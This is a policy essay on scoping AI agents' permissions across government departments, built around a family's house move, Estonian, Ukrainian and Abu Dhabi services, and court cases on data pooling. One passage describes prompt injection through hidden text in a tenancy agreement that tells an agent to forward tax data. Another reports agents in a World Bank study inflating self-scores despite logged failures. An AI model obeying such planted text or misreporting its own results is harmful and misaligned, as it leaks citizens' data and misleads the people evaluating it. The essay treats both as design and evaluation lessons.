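# Scoping permissions for AI agents that act across separate government departments

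## What an agent needs to complete a request that crosses departments

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that plans steps and uses other systems to complete a task. Governments have begun to offer agents in public services, and citizens have begun to use their own agents on government websites. Many requests to the state involve several departments. Here, "department" means any public body with its own data and legal powers, including agencies, registers and municipalities. Each department keeps records and makes decisions under its own law. An agent that completes a request across departments therefore needs permissions (rights to read particular data or take a particular action) from bodies that follow different rules. Scoping those permissions means specifying which data or action each one covers, for whom, for what purpose and until when.

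A web form leads the citizen through steps that an official set beforehand, whereas an agent works out the steps itself while a person sets the goal and the boundaries. A working group of government officials describes this change in the OECD's *Governing with agentic AI* (2026) and thinks that capabilities are developing faster than the arrangements for governing them. A department that does not know the steps in advance cannot easily list the permissions they will require.

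### A family moves house

Suppose a parent moves to another town with a partner and a daughter, and asks an agent, in a single request, to change the family's address, apply for housing benefit, and transfer the daughter's school place. Countries divide this work differently, so the steps below are only an illustration.

| Department | Data read | Action taken | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population register | Current address, household members, proof of the new tenancy | File a notice of the move | The family's official residence changes, and other departments rely on the new address |
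| Tax office | Last year's assessed income of both adults | Request an income statement for the benefits agency | None by itself; the statement becomes evidence in the benefit claim |
| Benefits agency | Rent, household size, income statement | Submit a claim with the parent's declaration that it is true | The agency must decide the claim; a false declaration can lead to repayment or a penalty |
| Municipality | Child's age, new address, school record | Apply for a new school place and give up the old one | The child gains a right to the new place and loses the old one |

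The short instruction leaves out some awkward details. The benefit claim depends on the income of both adults, so the tax office would release data about a partner who never instructed the agent. The school record may mention a learning difficulty, which the municipality needs to know about but the benefits agency does not. The order of the steps also matters, because if the agent gives up the old school place before the new school has confirmed, another child may take the old place and the agent will not be able to get it back.

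### Identity, authority and two ways to misuse them

Authentication establishes who is making a request, while authorisation determines what that party may do. When the parent logs in to the population register with an electronic identity, the login authenticates the parent but does not show whether they may change the daughter's registered address, which depends on custody. An agent complicates both checks because the register now has to establish which agent is calling, who its principal is (the person or body on whose behalf it acts), and whether the principal gave it this task.

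The easy way around the complication is impersonation, in which the agent uses the parent's own login and the receiving system identifies only the parent. No department has to change anything. But the agent then holds every right the parent holds, including those unrelated to moving house, and the log records the agent's actions as the parent's, even though the parent may never have known about them. Under delegation, the agent acts for the parent under its own identity, and the receiving system identifies both. The register can then give the agent fewer rights than the parent has, and an investigator can later tell which of them took an action.

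A tightly scoped permission for the tax office might let an agent read last year's assessed income for two named adults, solely for one housing benefit claim, and only until the agency has received the information. This follows the rule of least privilege, under which a program or person gets only the permissions its task needs.

Limits matter because somebody may try to turn the agent against its principal or a third party. For example, the agent has to read the tenancy agreement to find the rent, and a stranger wrote that agreement. It could contain a line, in white type on a white page, with instructions for AI systems to forward the household's tax data to an outside address. This is prompt injection, in which an agent treats text planted in the material it reads as an instruction.

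A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its own authority for someone else. For example, a benefits agency might run an agent with standing access to everybody's income data, and a claimant might enter a neighbour's personal number as a member of the household. If the tax office checks only the agent's authority, it will send the neighbour's income, which the claimant has no right to see, even though every check has worked as designed. Prompt injection can also produce a confused deputy, but this example needs no hidden text, and a conventional program with the same access could make the same mistake.

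### Reading, acting and signing

Estonia has started to turn these concepts into requirements for public bodies. The Estonian Information System Authority has a 1 million euro project, *Reason Reserve / Aruait*, on how a public service can verify whom an agent represents and what it may do. The project runs from May 2026 to April 2028. The authority asks service providers to distinguish between accessing information, performing actions, and obtaining approval or a signature. Permission to retrieve information should not automatically include permission to act, and a person may still need to approve or sign even when an agent is authorised to carry out a task.

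The moving-house table shows why. The agent only needs to obtain a figure from the tax office. A wrongful read would expose the family's finances but would not change their legal position. The notice to the population register does change it, because other departments then treat the new town as the family's home. In the benefit claim, the parent also declares that the facts are true and bears the consequences if they are not. An agent can fill in the declaration, but whether it can make the declaration on the parent's behalf depends on the law on signatures, not on technical access to the claim form.

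Keeping approval separate also helps catch ordinary errors. If the agent misreads a rent of 600 euros as 900, a parent who reviews the claim before signing has a fair chance of noticing. If a single permission covered reading, filing and signing, the parent would first hear of the mistake when the agency asked for its money back.

However, a parent who must confirm every step at four departments gains little over filling in the forms, and may start approving steps without reading them. The Estonian Information System Authority has not yet decided which steps to automate and which need a person, and plans to work this out by testing one complete service process. For now, the distinction is a sensible but untested design rule. The project also focuses on the department's side of the transaction, while a companion Estonian initiative on AI identity covers how a person or business grants an agent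 its authority.

### Agents that governments run and agents that citizens bring

How much a department can verify depends heavily on who supplied the agent. Parazzoli and Monge (2026), in *We need “semantic” alignment on AI government agents*, distinguish agents deployed *by* government from agents deployed *onto* it. A government that deploys its own agent procures and hosts it, controls the data flows and is accountable for the result. It can test the agent before release and write limits into the contract.

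None of this is possible when the parent sends a commercial assistant to the municipality's website. Parazzoli and Monge write that such an agent "arrives already acting". The municipality did not choose the model, cannot see the prompt, and cannot tell whether the parent intended what the agent submitted. It also bears the cost of the traffic. Agents can file applications and appeals much faster than people can, and Parazzoli and Monge expect administrative capacity to go to whoever has the most effective agent. They see a possible middle ground in which citizens use their own tools but authenticate through government identity, and governments admit certified agents through controlled gateways.

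A government agent that serves everybody is likely to accumulate standing access to everybody's data, which makes it vulnerable to the confused deputy problem, where someone without access tricks the agent into using its own on their behalf. A citizen's agent usually starts with no recognised authority, so the citizen may be tempted to give it a password.

### What works now

Announcements in this field use the word "agent" loosely, for many kinds of system. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) sorts government AI into hand-coded, glass-box, black-box, general-purpose and agentic systems, because each type has different consequences for values such as accountability. In its sample of highly cited research papers, 41% drew conclusions more general than the system under study could support. The services below range from answering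 questions to renewing licences, so conclusions about one may not apply to another.

Ukraine's Diia.AI is an assistant inside Diia, the state's portal and mobile app for public services. It began on the portal in autumn 2025, where it gained the ability to issue income certificates. It reached the app on 14 May 2026 as an open beta running on Google's Gemini model. The launch notice, the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine's *Diia.AI on mobile* (2026), lists three functions: residence certificates for adults, residence certificates for children, and traffic fines. For a fine, the assistant sends a notification and a payment link. The assistant advises on far more services than it can carry out. Even before the app launch, it gave guidance on more than 150 services, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine eyes AI agents that offer government services to citizens automatically*.

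*От цифрового к агентивному государству* (24 Канал, September 2026), a column by Roman Kyslyi, Ukraine's chief AI officer, describes a newer function that crosses an organisational boundary. When a user asks in the chat for a credit history, the agent checks whether the user is still entitled to a free report that year, supplies the tax number that the state has already verified, sends the request to a credit bureau, and returns the report as a PDF. Kyslyi writes that the system masks personal data before a request reaches the cloud language model, and that the bureau receives information only when the user asks for the report.

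That involves one person, one outside body and one document, and it changes nobody's legal position. The same column describes the moving-house request as a plan that Ukraine's officials have not yet carried out. A user would write "moved to another city", and the AI would identify the services needed and put them in order.

EconoTimes' *Ukraine's Diia AI Agent Reached 3 Million Citizens in Its First Month* reports that the ministry counted 3 million users of the app's agent in that month, and that the older portal assistant had received 2 million messages from more than 350,000 people by June. Neither figure shows how many people got the document they wanted. The ministry also plans for Diia to suggest benefits and programmes on its own, using register data such as student status. The first such service is due by the end of 2026, according to InternetUA's *"Дія" почне сама пропонувати потрібні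 державні послуги для громадян* (2026). The software would then read people's records before they had asked for anything, so a permission scope tied to a citizen's request would no longer cover that access.

Abu Dhabi has gone further in letting software act. Its TAMM app brings together more than 1,000 services, and over 40 government entities are involved in the emirate's AI programme, according to *TAMM & AI in Government* (Yovchev, 2026). The app's AutoGov feature, launched in October 2025, renews licences, pays bills and books routine health appointments for residents, who only have to opt in once. The official Ruba Al Hassan said of car registration, "I enter my preferences, give my consent, and then I forget about it" (Rashid, 2026, *Abu Dhabi Invests $3.5 Billion in AI-Powered Government to Automate Public Services*).

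One consent thus covers a series of future actions, nearly the opposite of Estonia's separate approvals. This seems reasonable for a car registration, which changes little from year to year. It would work less well for the family's housing benefit, because rent and income change and each claim contains a fresh declaration. Health data raises another doubt. Abu Dhabi's rules let providers share medical records through a common exchange without written consent, and Rashid found it unclear what permission later use by AI requires, or whether patients can refuse AI analysis and still let their doctors use the records. Stanciuc (2026), in *Abu Dhabi’s AI-native government runs daily life*, calls Abu Dhabi's system a model that no democracy can copy. That may be too strong for licence renewals, but Al Hassan partly credits the emirate's progress to departments agreeing on a shared goal before talks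 begin, which few governments can count on.

The UAE Government (2026) has mandated agentic AI in 50% of government sectors, services and operations nationwide by 2028. A national committee has issued a design guide under which assistants identify the steps, use available information and carry out "authorised actions". The 50% target does not specify what any department must let agents do.

Estonia is deploying Bürokratt, an AI-based assistant that Parazzoli and Monge say is built on decades of interoperable infrastructure. Reason Reserve has yet to produce Estonia's rules for agents that act on a citizen's behalf, and in October 2026 it had not set a date for its market consultation.

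The United States launched America.gov in September 2026 as an information service. It draws on more than 29,000 official sources and can guide a person through an application but cannot file one (Oberoi, 2026, *The US government now has an AI chatbot*). Users need no account and do not identify themselves, so the service needs almost none of what this section has described. That will change if it starts to handle forms, applications and renewals across agencies in 2027, as planned.

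### How far outside agents get

The best evidence on agents that citizens bring themselves comes from *RADAR* (Jordan, Peixoto and Ramos-Maqueda, 2026), in which a World Bank team compared how well AI systems describe public services with how well they reach them in 166 countries. To test descriptions, the team asked four models (GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek) simple English questions about 20 services. Two of the models then scored the replies from 0 to 10, mostly on whether they were specific, detailed and traceable to an official source. Neither model scored its own answers. To test access, agents tried to obtain a birth certificate online, or a passport where that was not possible. Some agents read the code of the web pages and others worked from screenshots. All of them stopped where the site required a login.

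Every country scored higher on description than on reach, by 2.37 points on average. The two measures use different tasks and rubrics, so the direction of the gap is more informative than its size. Estonia came first overall with 8.18, and its gap was only 0.92. The United Arab Emirates ranked 123rd with 5.64 and had one of the widest gaps, about 4.77. The study tested visiting agents, not TAMM's own, so this result is consistent with Abu Dhabi's ambitions. A state can run a capable agent even if other agents have difficulty using its services. A good record in digital government did not guarantee access either. The United Nations' e-government index accounted for 69% of the variation between countries in the chat scores, but only 24% and 27% in the two agent modes.

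The agent scores should be read with caution because they are based on a single service. Every page-reading agent also connected from one region of the United States, so a site that treats foreign visitors differently would score badly. The agents graded their own runs, and in the pilot they gave themselves nines and tens despite failures recorded in their logs. The researchers then required evidence for each score and had a second model audit the logs. The final runs date from spring 2026, and newer models would probably navigate the same sites more easily.

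Better navigation would not help the family much, though, because everything in the moving-house table is behind the login where these agents stopped. Jordan and colleagues do not consider that barrier a defect. They advise removing friction from public information such as fees and eligibility rules, but applications, payments and other legally consequential actions generally require authentication, consent and authorisation. In the longer run, they favour licensed agents to which citizens can grant digital powers of attorney.

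There are four competing views on what should happen behind the login. Some people would pool the data and give agents broad access, so that a single system can see the whole request and finish it. Their opponents would keep departments' data and powers separate, citing purpose limitation, the legal rule that data collected for one purpose may not be freely used for another. A third group would leave the records where they are and send narrow requests over a data exchange layer, which is shared infrastructure that lets departments query each other's records without merging them. Estonia's X-tee, which uses X-Road technology, is an example. A fourth group would have citizens delegate limited authority to an agent through a mandate, a machine-readable record of who authorises whom, to do what, and until when. These groups disagree about whether anyone can work out the smallest sufficient permission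 for a request like the family's, whether the limits hold when the agent makes a mistake or someone misleads it, and whether an investigator can trace misuse to a person or body that is accountable for it.

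## The case for pooling data and giving agents broad access

Supporters of pooling data begin with the work citizens do now to carry records between government offices. A parent who moves house, for example, collects an income statement from one office and delivers it to another, although both belong to the same state.

Supporters of pooling data make two arguments, which call for different permissions. The first is that it would improve services for people who ask for help, though an agent could in principle do this with only that household's records. The second is that it would help detect fraud, which requires investigators to compare everyone's records because the people committing it don't want to be scrutinized.

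### The service argument

*The Agentic State* (Ilves, Kilian and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from the Global Government Technology Centre Berlin, criticises the current practice of designing services around "life events", in which officials bundle the services people usually need on an occasion such as the birth of a child. The bundle can register the birth and arrange parental leave, but it does little for a single mother without citizenship who gives birth in another jurisdiction while at risk of losing her housing. Officials cannot design a bundle for every such combination, and even bundles for common events are expensive. Estonia has spent millions of euros redesigning services for major life events.

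An agent would assemble the bundle when somebody needed it. "Citizens simply state intent, and agents resolve full service flows dynamically," Ilves and colleagues write. In their example, after a storm damages a house, an agent files the insurance claim, applies for relief funds and schedules the inspection. They also want agents to tell people about programmes they probably qualify for. This seems to me the best reason for broad access, because a family cannot ask for a benefit it has never heard of, and an agent that sees only the housing claim cannot tell them that their daughter also qualifies for free school meals.

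An agent that has to ask at every step also has more chances to get stuck. The moving-house table contains four reads and four actions. If, for illustration, each one succeeds at the first attempt 95% of the time and failures are independent, all eight succeed about 66% of the time (0.95⁸). Pooling the four reads into one would leave five steps and raise the figure to about 77%. The improvement is limited because pooling removes requests for data but leaves the legal acts in place, such as the benefits agency's decision on the claim. Some refusals are also correct, as when the tax office withholds the partner's income because the partner has not agreed to share it.

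Ilves and colleagues write that "public administrations must secure real-time machine access to vast, diverse data pools", including documents, images, sensor streams and logs. They also want a standard identifier for every person, so that agents can match records from different sources. But they would attach privacy protections and purpose restrictions to individual fields and rows, and have software check each query against them. They cite with approval companies that run computations where the data is stored instead of moving it elsewhere.

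Under this design, the family's agent could technically reach the whole school record, but rules would check each query. They would release the note about a learning difficulty when the agent was arranging the school place and withhold it when the agent was filling in the benefit claim. The agent would have broad access, but the departments could keep their own databases instead of merging them into a single file.

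One of their proposals would create a new pool of data even if no departments merged their databases. With a citizen's consent, a public agent could act as a "data fiduciary" that keeps an up-to-date model of that person's eligibility, preferences and risk. The model would combine facts from many departments, and somebody would have to protect it.

The white paper sets out a vision, and its numbers are illustrative. Its benefit agent with over 97% accuracy, for example, shows the kind of target a government might set. Ilves and colleagues describe themselves as relatively optimistic about reliability and largely leave aside AI safety and regulation. They also expect agents to cope with scanned letters, old databases and inconsistent formats without "perfect data integration". If they are right, better agents weaken one of the older reasons for pooling data, which was that conventional software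 could not work across such different records.

### How fragmented services are

The OECD's *Digital Government Outlook 2026* (2026) reports survey evidence on fragmentation across 36 member countries and eight candidates for membership. The survey covers policies in place in 2023 and 2024, and has no 2025 results for the United States. Systems that let public bodies exchange data exist in 83% of member countries, yet people "must still know what to request, when to apply and where to go". Use of digital identity also varies widely, from more than 90% of the population in nine countries to less than half in twelve.

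According to the OECD, shared systems are underused because often no single institution has the mandate to drive adoption, and because service providers face few requirements to use them and get too little practical help. A merged database would not fix any of these problems by itself. The OECD recommends making departments use the shared infrastructure they already have, so its evidence supports coordination more than pooling.

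The survey also doesn't measure how much fragmentation burdens families. Its questions concern systems and policies, and government officials supplied the answers, which the OECD then checked. Only 44% of countries have a government-wide initiative to analyse how people use services, and most governments lack the tools to find where users give up. Only 64% have formal standards for assessing data quality. That should worry anyone planning to pool data, because every department may then act on a wrong entry that would otherwise do mostly local damage.

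### The fraud argument and the 2025 executive order

Fraud is a stronger reason to pool data. If a claimant tells the benefits agency that he lives alone, while the population register lists a partner at his address, the agency could catch this without a pool by running a routine query about each new claimant. But if somebody claims in two municipalities under slightly different names and has both payments sent to one bank account, neither municipality has any reason to ask about the other's claimants, so the fraud becomes visible only when somebody compares the two complete lists.

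The United States has gone furthest in acting on this argument. President Trump signed the White House's *Stopping Waste, Fraud, and Abuse by Eliminating Information Silos*, an executive order, on 20 March 2025. It instructs the heads of federal agencies to do the following, as far as the law allows:

- Give officials designated by the president or by agency heads "full and prompt access" to all unclassified records, data and IT systems, for purposes related to finding and eliminating waste, fraud and abuse.
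- Authorise the sharing and consolidation of unclassified records, both within and between agencies.
- Rescind or change, within 30 days, any guidance that stands in the way, and report to the president's budget office on regulations that might need to go too.
- Secure "unfettered access" to data from every state programme that receives federal money, including data that third parties hold.

A separate clause gives the Department of Labor access to all unemployment data and payment records. The accompanying White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Eliminates Information Silos* (2025), also presents consolidation as an aim of the order.

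Judged by the elements of a scope, the order's permission is about as wide as possible. It covers all unclassified data for a purpose that could justify looking at almost any payment, with no end date and no required link to a particular case. The order also does not mention AI agents or finishing a citizen's request. The American experience is therefore a test of broad access by officials, mostly for enforcement, and only indirectly of the service argument.

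It is also a poor test of savings, because the order includes no estimate of how much money joined data should recover and does not require agencies to report how much it has recovered. The reports it does require cover regulations and the classification of documents. Without figures that separate recovered payments from other cuts, nobody can credit a given saving to data sharing. Evaluation is often missing in other countries too, as only a quarter of those in the OECD survey carry out a cost-benefit analysis after a digital project is finished.

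### Social Security records and voter rolls

Several of the best-documented cases of data sharing originated outside that order. One began with an executive order on elections, signed five days later, which led the Department of Homeland Security to rebuild SAVE (Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements). Congress created this system in 1986 to check the immigration status of noncitizens who apply for certain benefits.

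*League of Women Voters v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2026), an order from the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, describes the system before it changed. A benefits office usually asked about one person and supplied an immigration number, and Homeland Security searched its own records and replied. The system could not ordinarily check somebody born in the United States, search by Social Security number or process a list.

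The new version does all three. A state election office uploads names, dates of birth and full or partial Social Security numbers, and Homeland Security passes them to the Social Security Administration. That agency compares them with its own files and reports which details match and whether each person is a citizen, foreign-born or dead. Homeland Security then makes the results available to the state.

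This did not require merging the two databases, because the Social Security Administration still holds its records and answers queries. On a diagram, the system would look like a modest exchange between two agencies, but it is broad because a state can ask about every voter at once without having grounds to doubt any of them. The agency also shares more data than the question requires. If a state submits only part of a Social Security number and the agency finds a match, it gives Homeland Security the full number to keep.

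The results illustrate a general difficulty with searching everybody for something rare. According to NPR's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026), the government reported that SAVE had verified more than 65 million voters in 26 states and flagged 28,635, about four in every 10,000, as potential noncitizens. Some of those flagged were citizens, because the system cannot confirm the citizenship of certain people born abroad who later naturalised. The plaintiffs told the Supreme Court that the government had not released an error rate.

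If SAVE wrongly flagged just one citizen in 5,000, a hypothetical rate, it would produce about 13,000 false flags among 65 million people, or nearly half of all the flags. The number of flags therefore can't be treated as the number of frauds. A person still has to check each flag, and an eligible voter may have to produce papers in the meantime.

In June 2026 a federal judge, Sparkle Sooknanan, blocked the rebuilt SAVE system for violating the Social Security Act, the Privacy Act (the main federal law on how agencies handle personal records) and the Administrative Procedure Act. On 4 September the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend her ruling, partly because the government had raised its central arguments too late. Three weeks later the Supreme Court suspended it by 6 votes to 3, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court allows Trump administration to use SAVE database*. The majority reasoned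 that the block also prevented checks on individual voters, which federal law allows in the 90 days before an election. The government may therefore use SAVE for now, while the appeal continues.

### Tax addresses and personnel files

The government has done worse in a court case about tax records. In July 2025 the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) began processing requests from Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) for the last known addresses of up to 1.28 million people. The IRS had handed over 47,289 records by the time a judge stopped the sharing, according to Raymond (2026) in *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules*.

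The law required ICE to supply an address for each taxpayer before the IRS could release anything. The IRS checked only that the address field contained a five- or nine-digit number, which did not have to be a real postcode. The requests passed, but the check did not test whether ICE had supplied an address. Judge Cornelia Pillard wrote that the practice "automates the review of millions of records without any individual review". An AI agent with broad access could repeat this failure very quickly if a department tested only whether the agent's requests were complete.

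On 8 September 2026, a three-judge panel of the D.C. Circuit unanimously upheld the preliminary injunction against the IRS-ICE taxpayer data sharing agreement (Bramwell, 2026, *Appeals Court Upholds Block on IRS-ICE Taxpayer Data Sharing Agreement*). A court can issue a preliminary injunction before it has finally decided a case, and Law360's *DC Circ. Affirms Injunction Against IRS-ICE Data Sharing* accordingly says the arrangement "likely" violates the law.

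The government's most complete defeat in court concerned data on its own staff. In January 2025, two months before the order on silos, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) began giving the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team then led by Elon Musk, access to its records. OPM holds sensitive files on tens of millions of federal employees, retirees and job applicants. *Victory! Court Rules OPM Data Disclosure to DOGE Is Unlawful* (Trujillo, 2026), an account from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reports that Judge Denise Cote ruled the access unlawful on 20 October 2026.

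Cote found two breaches of the Privacy Act, one concerning disclosure between agencies and the other concerning the duty to keep records secure and confidential. She also found no evidence that a modernisation agenda had prompted OPM to grant about twenty DOGE staff such sweeping access. This matters because supporters of pooling usually justify it on grounds of efficiency. The court has yet to decide on a remedy.

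Other disputes are at earlier stages:

- **Social Security data:** A Maryland judge has allowed the plaintiffs to gather evidence on whether DOGE ignored her orders to stop accessing the data, according to Law360's *Gov't Arg. For DOGE Access Stay Is 'Red Herring,' Judge Says*.
- **Federal employees' data:** A proposed class action over the sharing of personal information with DOGE may proceed, Law360's *DOGE Data-Privacy Suit Survives Reconsideration Bid* reports.
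- **Driving licences:** A Virginia judge has barred the administration from obtaining millions of commercial drivers' records from a national database. The government is appealing, according to Law360's *DOJ Seeks To Pause Order Blocking Demand For Driver Data*.

These cases do not establish that joining government records is always unlawful, because the main rulings rest on statutes, which Congress could change. When the administration complained that the tax ruling hindered law enforcement, Pillard replied that this was "a gripe with Congress, not the court". A government that wanted a lawful pool could ask the legislature to authorize one. It would then have to state which records it wanted to join and why, which the order on silos did not do.

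### One credential for four departments

Pooling also increases what a thief can get by stealing one credential, which is a password, key or other proof that a system accepts before it grants access. Suppose the family's agent is a government service that uses one credential for the population register, the tax office, the benefits agency and the municipality. Anyone who steals it can find out where the family lives, what the adults earn and which school the daughter attends. If the credential also allows actions, the thief can file a false change of address or give up her school place. Because the service works for everybody, the same theft exposes other families too.

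If the agent has a separate credential for each of the four departments, a thief who steals the one for the benefits agency learns about rent and household size but has to break in again to reach the school record. Narrow permissions also limit what the agent can give away if hidden text in the tenancy agreement misleads it, whereas broad permission would let it give away data from all four departments.

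Supporters of pooling reply that four weak systems may be worse than one strong one. A small municipality may have few security staff, whereas a central team could watch every query, install updates promptly and shut down a stolen credential everywhere at once. Pooling exposes fewer departments on average as long as the central system is breached less often than the average separate one. Suppose each of four departments has its own system, with a 5% chance of a serious breach in a year. On average, 0.2 departments are then exposed each year (4 × 0.05). A central system with a 2% chance of a breach exposes all four departments when it fails, which gives an average of 0.08 (4 × 0.02).

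Those percentages are invented, and the comparison understates the risk of the central system because it counts a breach of four departments as only four times as bad as a breach of one. Linked records can do more harm than that. An address, for example, is far more dangerous to a parent hiding from a violent former partner when it comes with the name of the child's school. A larger store of data also attracts more capable attackers, so the central system would have to be considerably safer than the ones it replaced.

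There is little evidence that central systems achieve this. Ilves and colleagues describe data platforms that enforce access rules automatically and record where data came from and how people used it. These safeguards are plausible, and companies increasingly use them, but the white paper's chapter on data does not compare breaches in central and separate systems.

In the OPM case, senior officials opened the records themselves. It was not an outside attack on a carefully controlled platform, so it does not refute the reply. But it points to a risk that better technology cannot remove. Whoever runs a central system can relax its controls, and one such decision affects everyone whose data the system holds. OPM has since withdrawn DOGE's database access, but that does not delete data already copied. The plaintiffs are still asking for the deletion of any copies that DOGE staff kept, according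 to Federal News Network's *OPM unlawfully let DOGE access sensitive federal employee data, judge rules* (2026).

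## The case for keeping departments' data and powers apart

The Office of Personnel Management lost control of its files because its own officials opened them. Advocates of separation conclude from cases like this that no single office should hold everything, because it could then give everything away. They would leave each department with its own records and powers, and an agent that needed two departments would have to satisfy both.

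They defend the walls for several reasons, though, and the reasons don't all call for the same limit on an agent.

### What the walls are for

The broadest worry is that joining departments' data gives officials more power over people. An official who can see a person's income, health, family and political activity on one screen can put pressure on that person in ways that a tax inspector with a tax file cannot. Because the danger lies in the joined record, an agent could serve a family at four departments but should not keep the data it has assembled, and nobody should be able to run it on the whole population. Joining departments' powers is also a worry, because if one piece of software can find a discrepancy, declare a debt and take the money from somebody's wages, a second department has no chance to object.

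Purpose limitation restricts the reuse of data. The benefits agency needs the family's rent to work out a claim, and could use the same figure to check the landlord's tax return. That check may be worthwhile, but the parent supplied the figure for the claim. To respect purpose limitation, a permission has to end with the task, and a new use needs its own legal basis even if no new data is transferred.

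One reason to bar particular recipients from data altogether is to keep people candid. People tell a doctor how much they drink, or give a tax office their real address, because they expect the information to stay there. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)* (Zimmer, 2005) explains that a physician may share a patient's symptoms or family history with another doctor to help with a diagnosis, but not the patient's name. Patients cannot check what the police would do with their medical files and react to the mere possibility of the police seeing them, so a promise to limit how the files are used may not be enough to keep patients candid. The state also loses, because some foreign workers will stop filing tax returns if they believe that immigration officers will read them.

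Keeping departments' data and powers apart also limits the damage from a breach, as the example of the stolen credential showed. This means using separate, short-lived credentials for each department and keeping no leftover copies of data, but it does not limit how often departments can exchange data.

Finally, departments use the same word for different things. A population register may count everyone at an address as one household, while a benefits agency counts only people who share their living costs, so a lodger is included in the first count but not the second. An agent that copies the number across will get the claim wrong, even if nobody has misused the data. Departments can fix this without blocking the transfer by sending each value with its definition and the period it covers, so that it can be translated.

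### The German census judgment

The classic legal statement of the worry about power comes from West Germany. The 1983 Census Act required residents to answer questions about their housing, work, education and sources of income, or face a fine. It also let municipalities compare the answers with their civil registers and correct the registers. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 15 December 1983* (1983) upheld the questions but struck down the comparison, along with two provisions that let statistical offices pass individual records, without names, to other authorities.

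The court reasoned that computers let authorities store facts indefinitely, retrieve them in seconds and combine them with facts from elsewhere into a nearly complete profile, while the person concerned has little control over the profile's accuracy or use. No piece of data is therefore insignificant, because its importance depends on what somebody can link it to. People who cannot tell "who knows what kind of personal information about them" may also try to avoid notice. For example, somebody who expects the authorities to record attendance at a political assembly may stay at home, which the court considered a loss to democracy as well as to that person.

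The court derived from this a right to "informational self-determination", under which individuals decide, in principle, how their data is disclosed and used. Parliament can restrict this right for an overriding public interest, but only through a law that citizens can understand, and only as far as necessary. When the state compels people to hand over identifiable data, the legislature must specify precisely what each kind of data is for, and authorities may not stockpile it for purposes not yet defined. The law must also prevent other uses, including when one authority asks another for administrative help.

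The court rejected the register comparison as an attempt to "combine what is generally incompatible". Statistical data must be collected broadly, for uses that nobody can foresee, and the court allowed this in return for confidentiality and early anonymisation. Administration deals with named people and must use their data for fixed purposes. The Act forbade officials from using census answers against the person who gave them, but the court found this insufficient because registration offices had to share data with other authorities, so citizens could not foresee where an answer would end up. The judges also argued that people who distrust a census do not answer it truthfully, which makes the statistics less useful.

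An agent with standing permission to do whatever a citizen asks would struggle to meet this standard, because the purpose is unknown until the citizen makes a request. But the court was ruling on information that the state demands. A parent who asks for a single data transfer to support one claim is in a different position from a resident filling in a compulsory form, and the judgment does not settle how much sharing a citizen may voluntarily allow.

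### American procedure

American law relies more on procedure. In *The Privacy Act of 1974*, Congress found that computers, while essential to efficient government, had greatly magnified the potential harm to privacy. The Act bans disclosing a person's record without their written consent, with a series of exceptions.

Two of the exceptions matter most for agents. The "need to know" exception lets an agency's staff see a record if their duties require it. An agent has no job description, so a sensible agency would limit it to the records needed for the current case and exclude those that might only be useful later. The "routine use" exception lets an agency disclose a record to outsiders for a purpose compatible with the one for which it collected the record. Agencies write and publish their own lists of routine uses, so the protection depends on how loosely they read "compatible".

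APDU's *Primer on the Privacy Act of 1974* (2026) stresses that the Act covers the whole life of a record and is about fair treatment as much as access. The Act lets people see their records, request amendments and sue. But it defines an "individual" as a citizen or permanent resident, so a family on temporary visas has none of these rights under it.

In 1988 Congress added rules to the Privacy Act for computer matching, the automated comparison of whole sets of records. Agencies must first sign a matching agreement stating the purpose, legal authority, records involved and expected results, including any savings. According to the Justice Department's Bureau of Justice Assistance, the amendments also require oversight boards, and give people notice and a chance to refute adverse information before they lose a benefit. An agency normally has to verify the information independently as well,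 so a match can prompt an inquiry but cannot decide a case. Judges have since applied the Privacy Act to the data consolidation of 2025. But matching agreements suit bulk comparisons better than an agent's work, because two agencies can describe a yearly comparison of payrolls and benefit rolls in advance but cannot easily describe every combination of records that a family's request might require.

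### Notice and explanation in Europe

In a Romanian case, as in the family's benefit claim, one public body held an income figure that another wanted. The tax authority sent the declared income of self-employed people to the national health insurance fund, which then demanded unpaid contributions. Smaranda Bara and others objected that nobody had told them about the transfer. Romanian law let public bodies send the fund data to establish who was insured, which covered names, addresses and identity numbers but not income. The tax authority and the fund had settled the details of the transfer in a protocol between themselves.

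In *Persons whose personal data are subject to transfer and processing* (2015), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled for citizens who had not been told that one public body was sending their data to another. A public body must tell people before it transfers their data to another public body for processing, and only legislation, not a private arrangement between the two agencies, can restrict this duty. The recipient must also tell people why it is processing the data, which categories of data are involved, and that they have a right to see and correct the data. The court did not require the citizens' consent, and it did not rule out a tax authority sending income data to an insurer.

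An agent could meet the duty to inform the parent fairly well, because it is already talking to the parent and can say what data it is about to fetch. It also transfers the partner's income data without talking to the partner, so somebody has to build a notice to the partner into the process.

The Dutch government's SyRI system (Systeem Risico Indicatie, or "system risk indication") combined records from different public bodies to flag possible fraud involving benefits, allowances or taxes. In *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), the Hague District Court held that the legislation behind SyRI violated Article 8 of the Convention, which protects private and family life. The court accepted that the state has a legitimate interest in catching fraud. But the government would not disclose the risk model, and the court found the legislation too opaque for anyone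 to verify how the system reached its results.

Seven parties brought the case, and the court ordered the government to stop using SyRI, according to ESCR-Net's *Nederlands Juristen Comite voor Mensenrechten et al v Netherlands* (2020). The campaign group Privacy First adds that several municipalities, including Rotterdam, had already stopped using it in 2019 and that the government did not appeal. The ruling matters most for agents that choose their own steps, because a department that cannot explain why its agent combined two records would have trouble defending the combination in court.

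None of these laws forbids departments from exchanging records. A government that stated its purposes, informed people and opened its rules to inspection could lawfully let an agent work across most of the boundaries in the moving-house table. It would still have to decide which transfers should happen.

### Nissenbaum's test for a data flow

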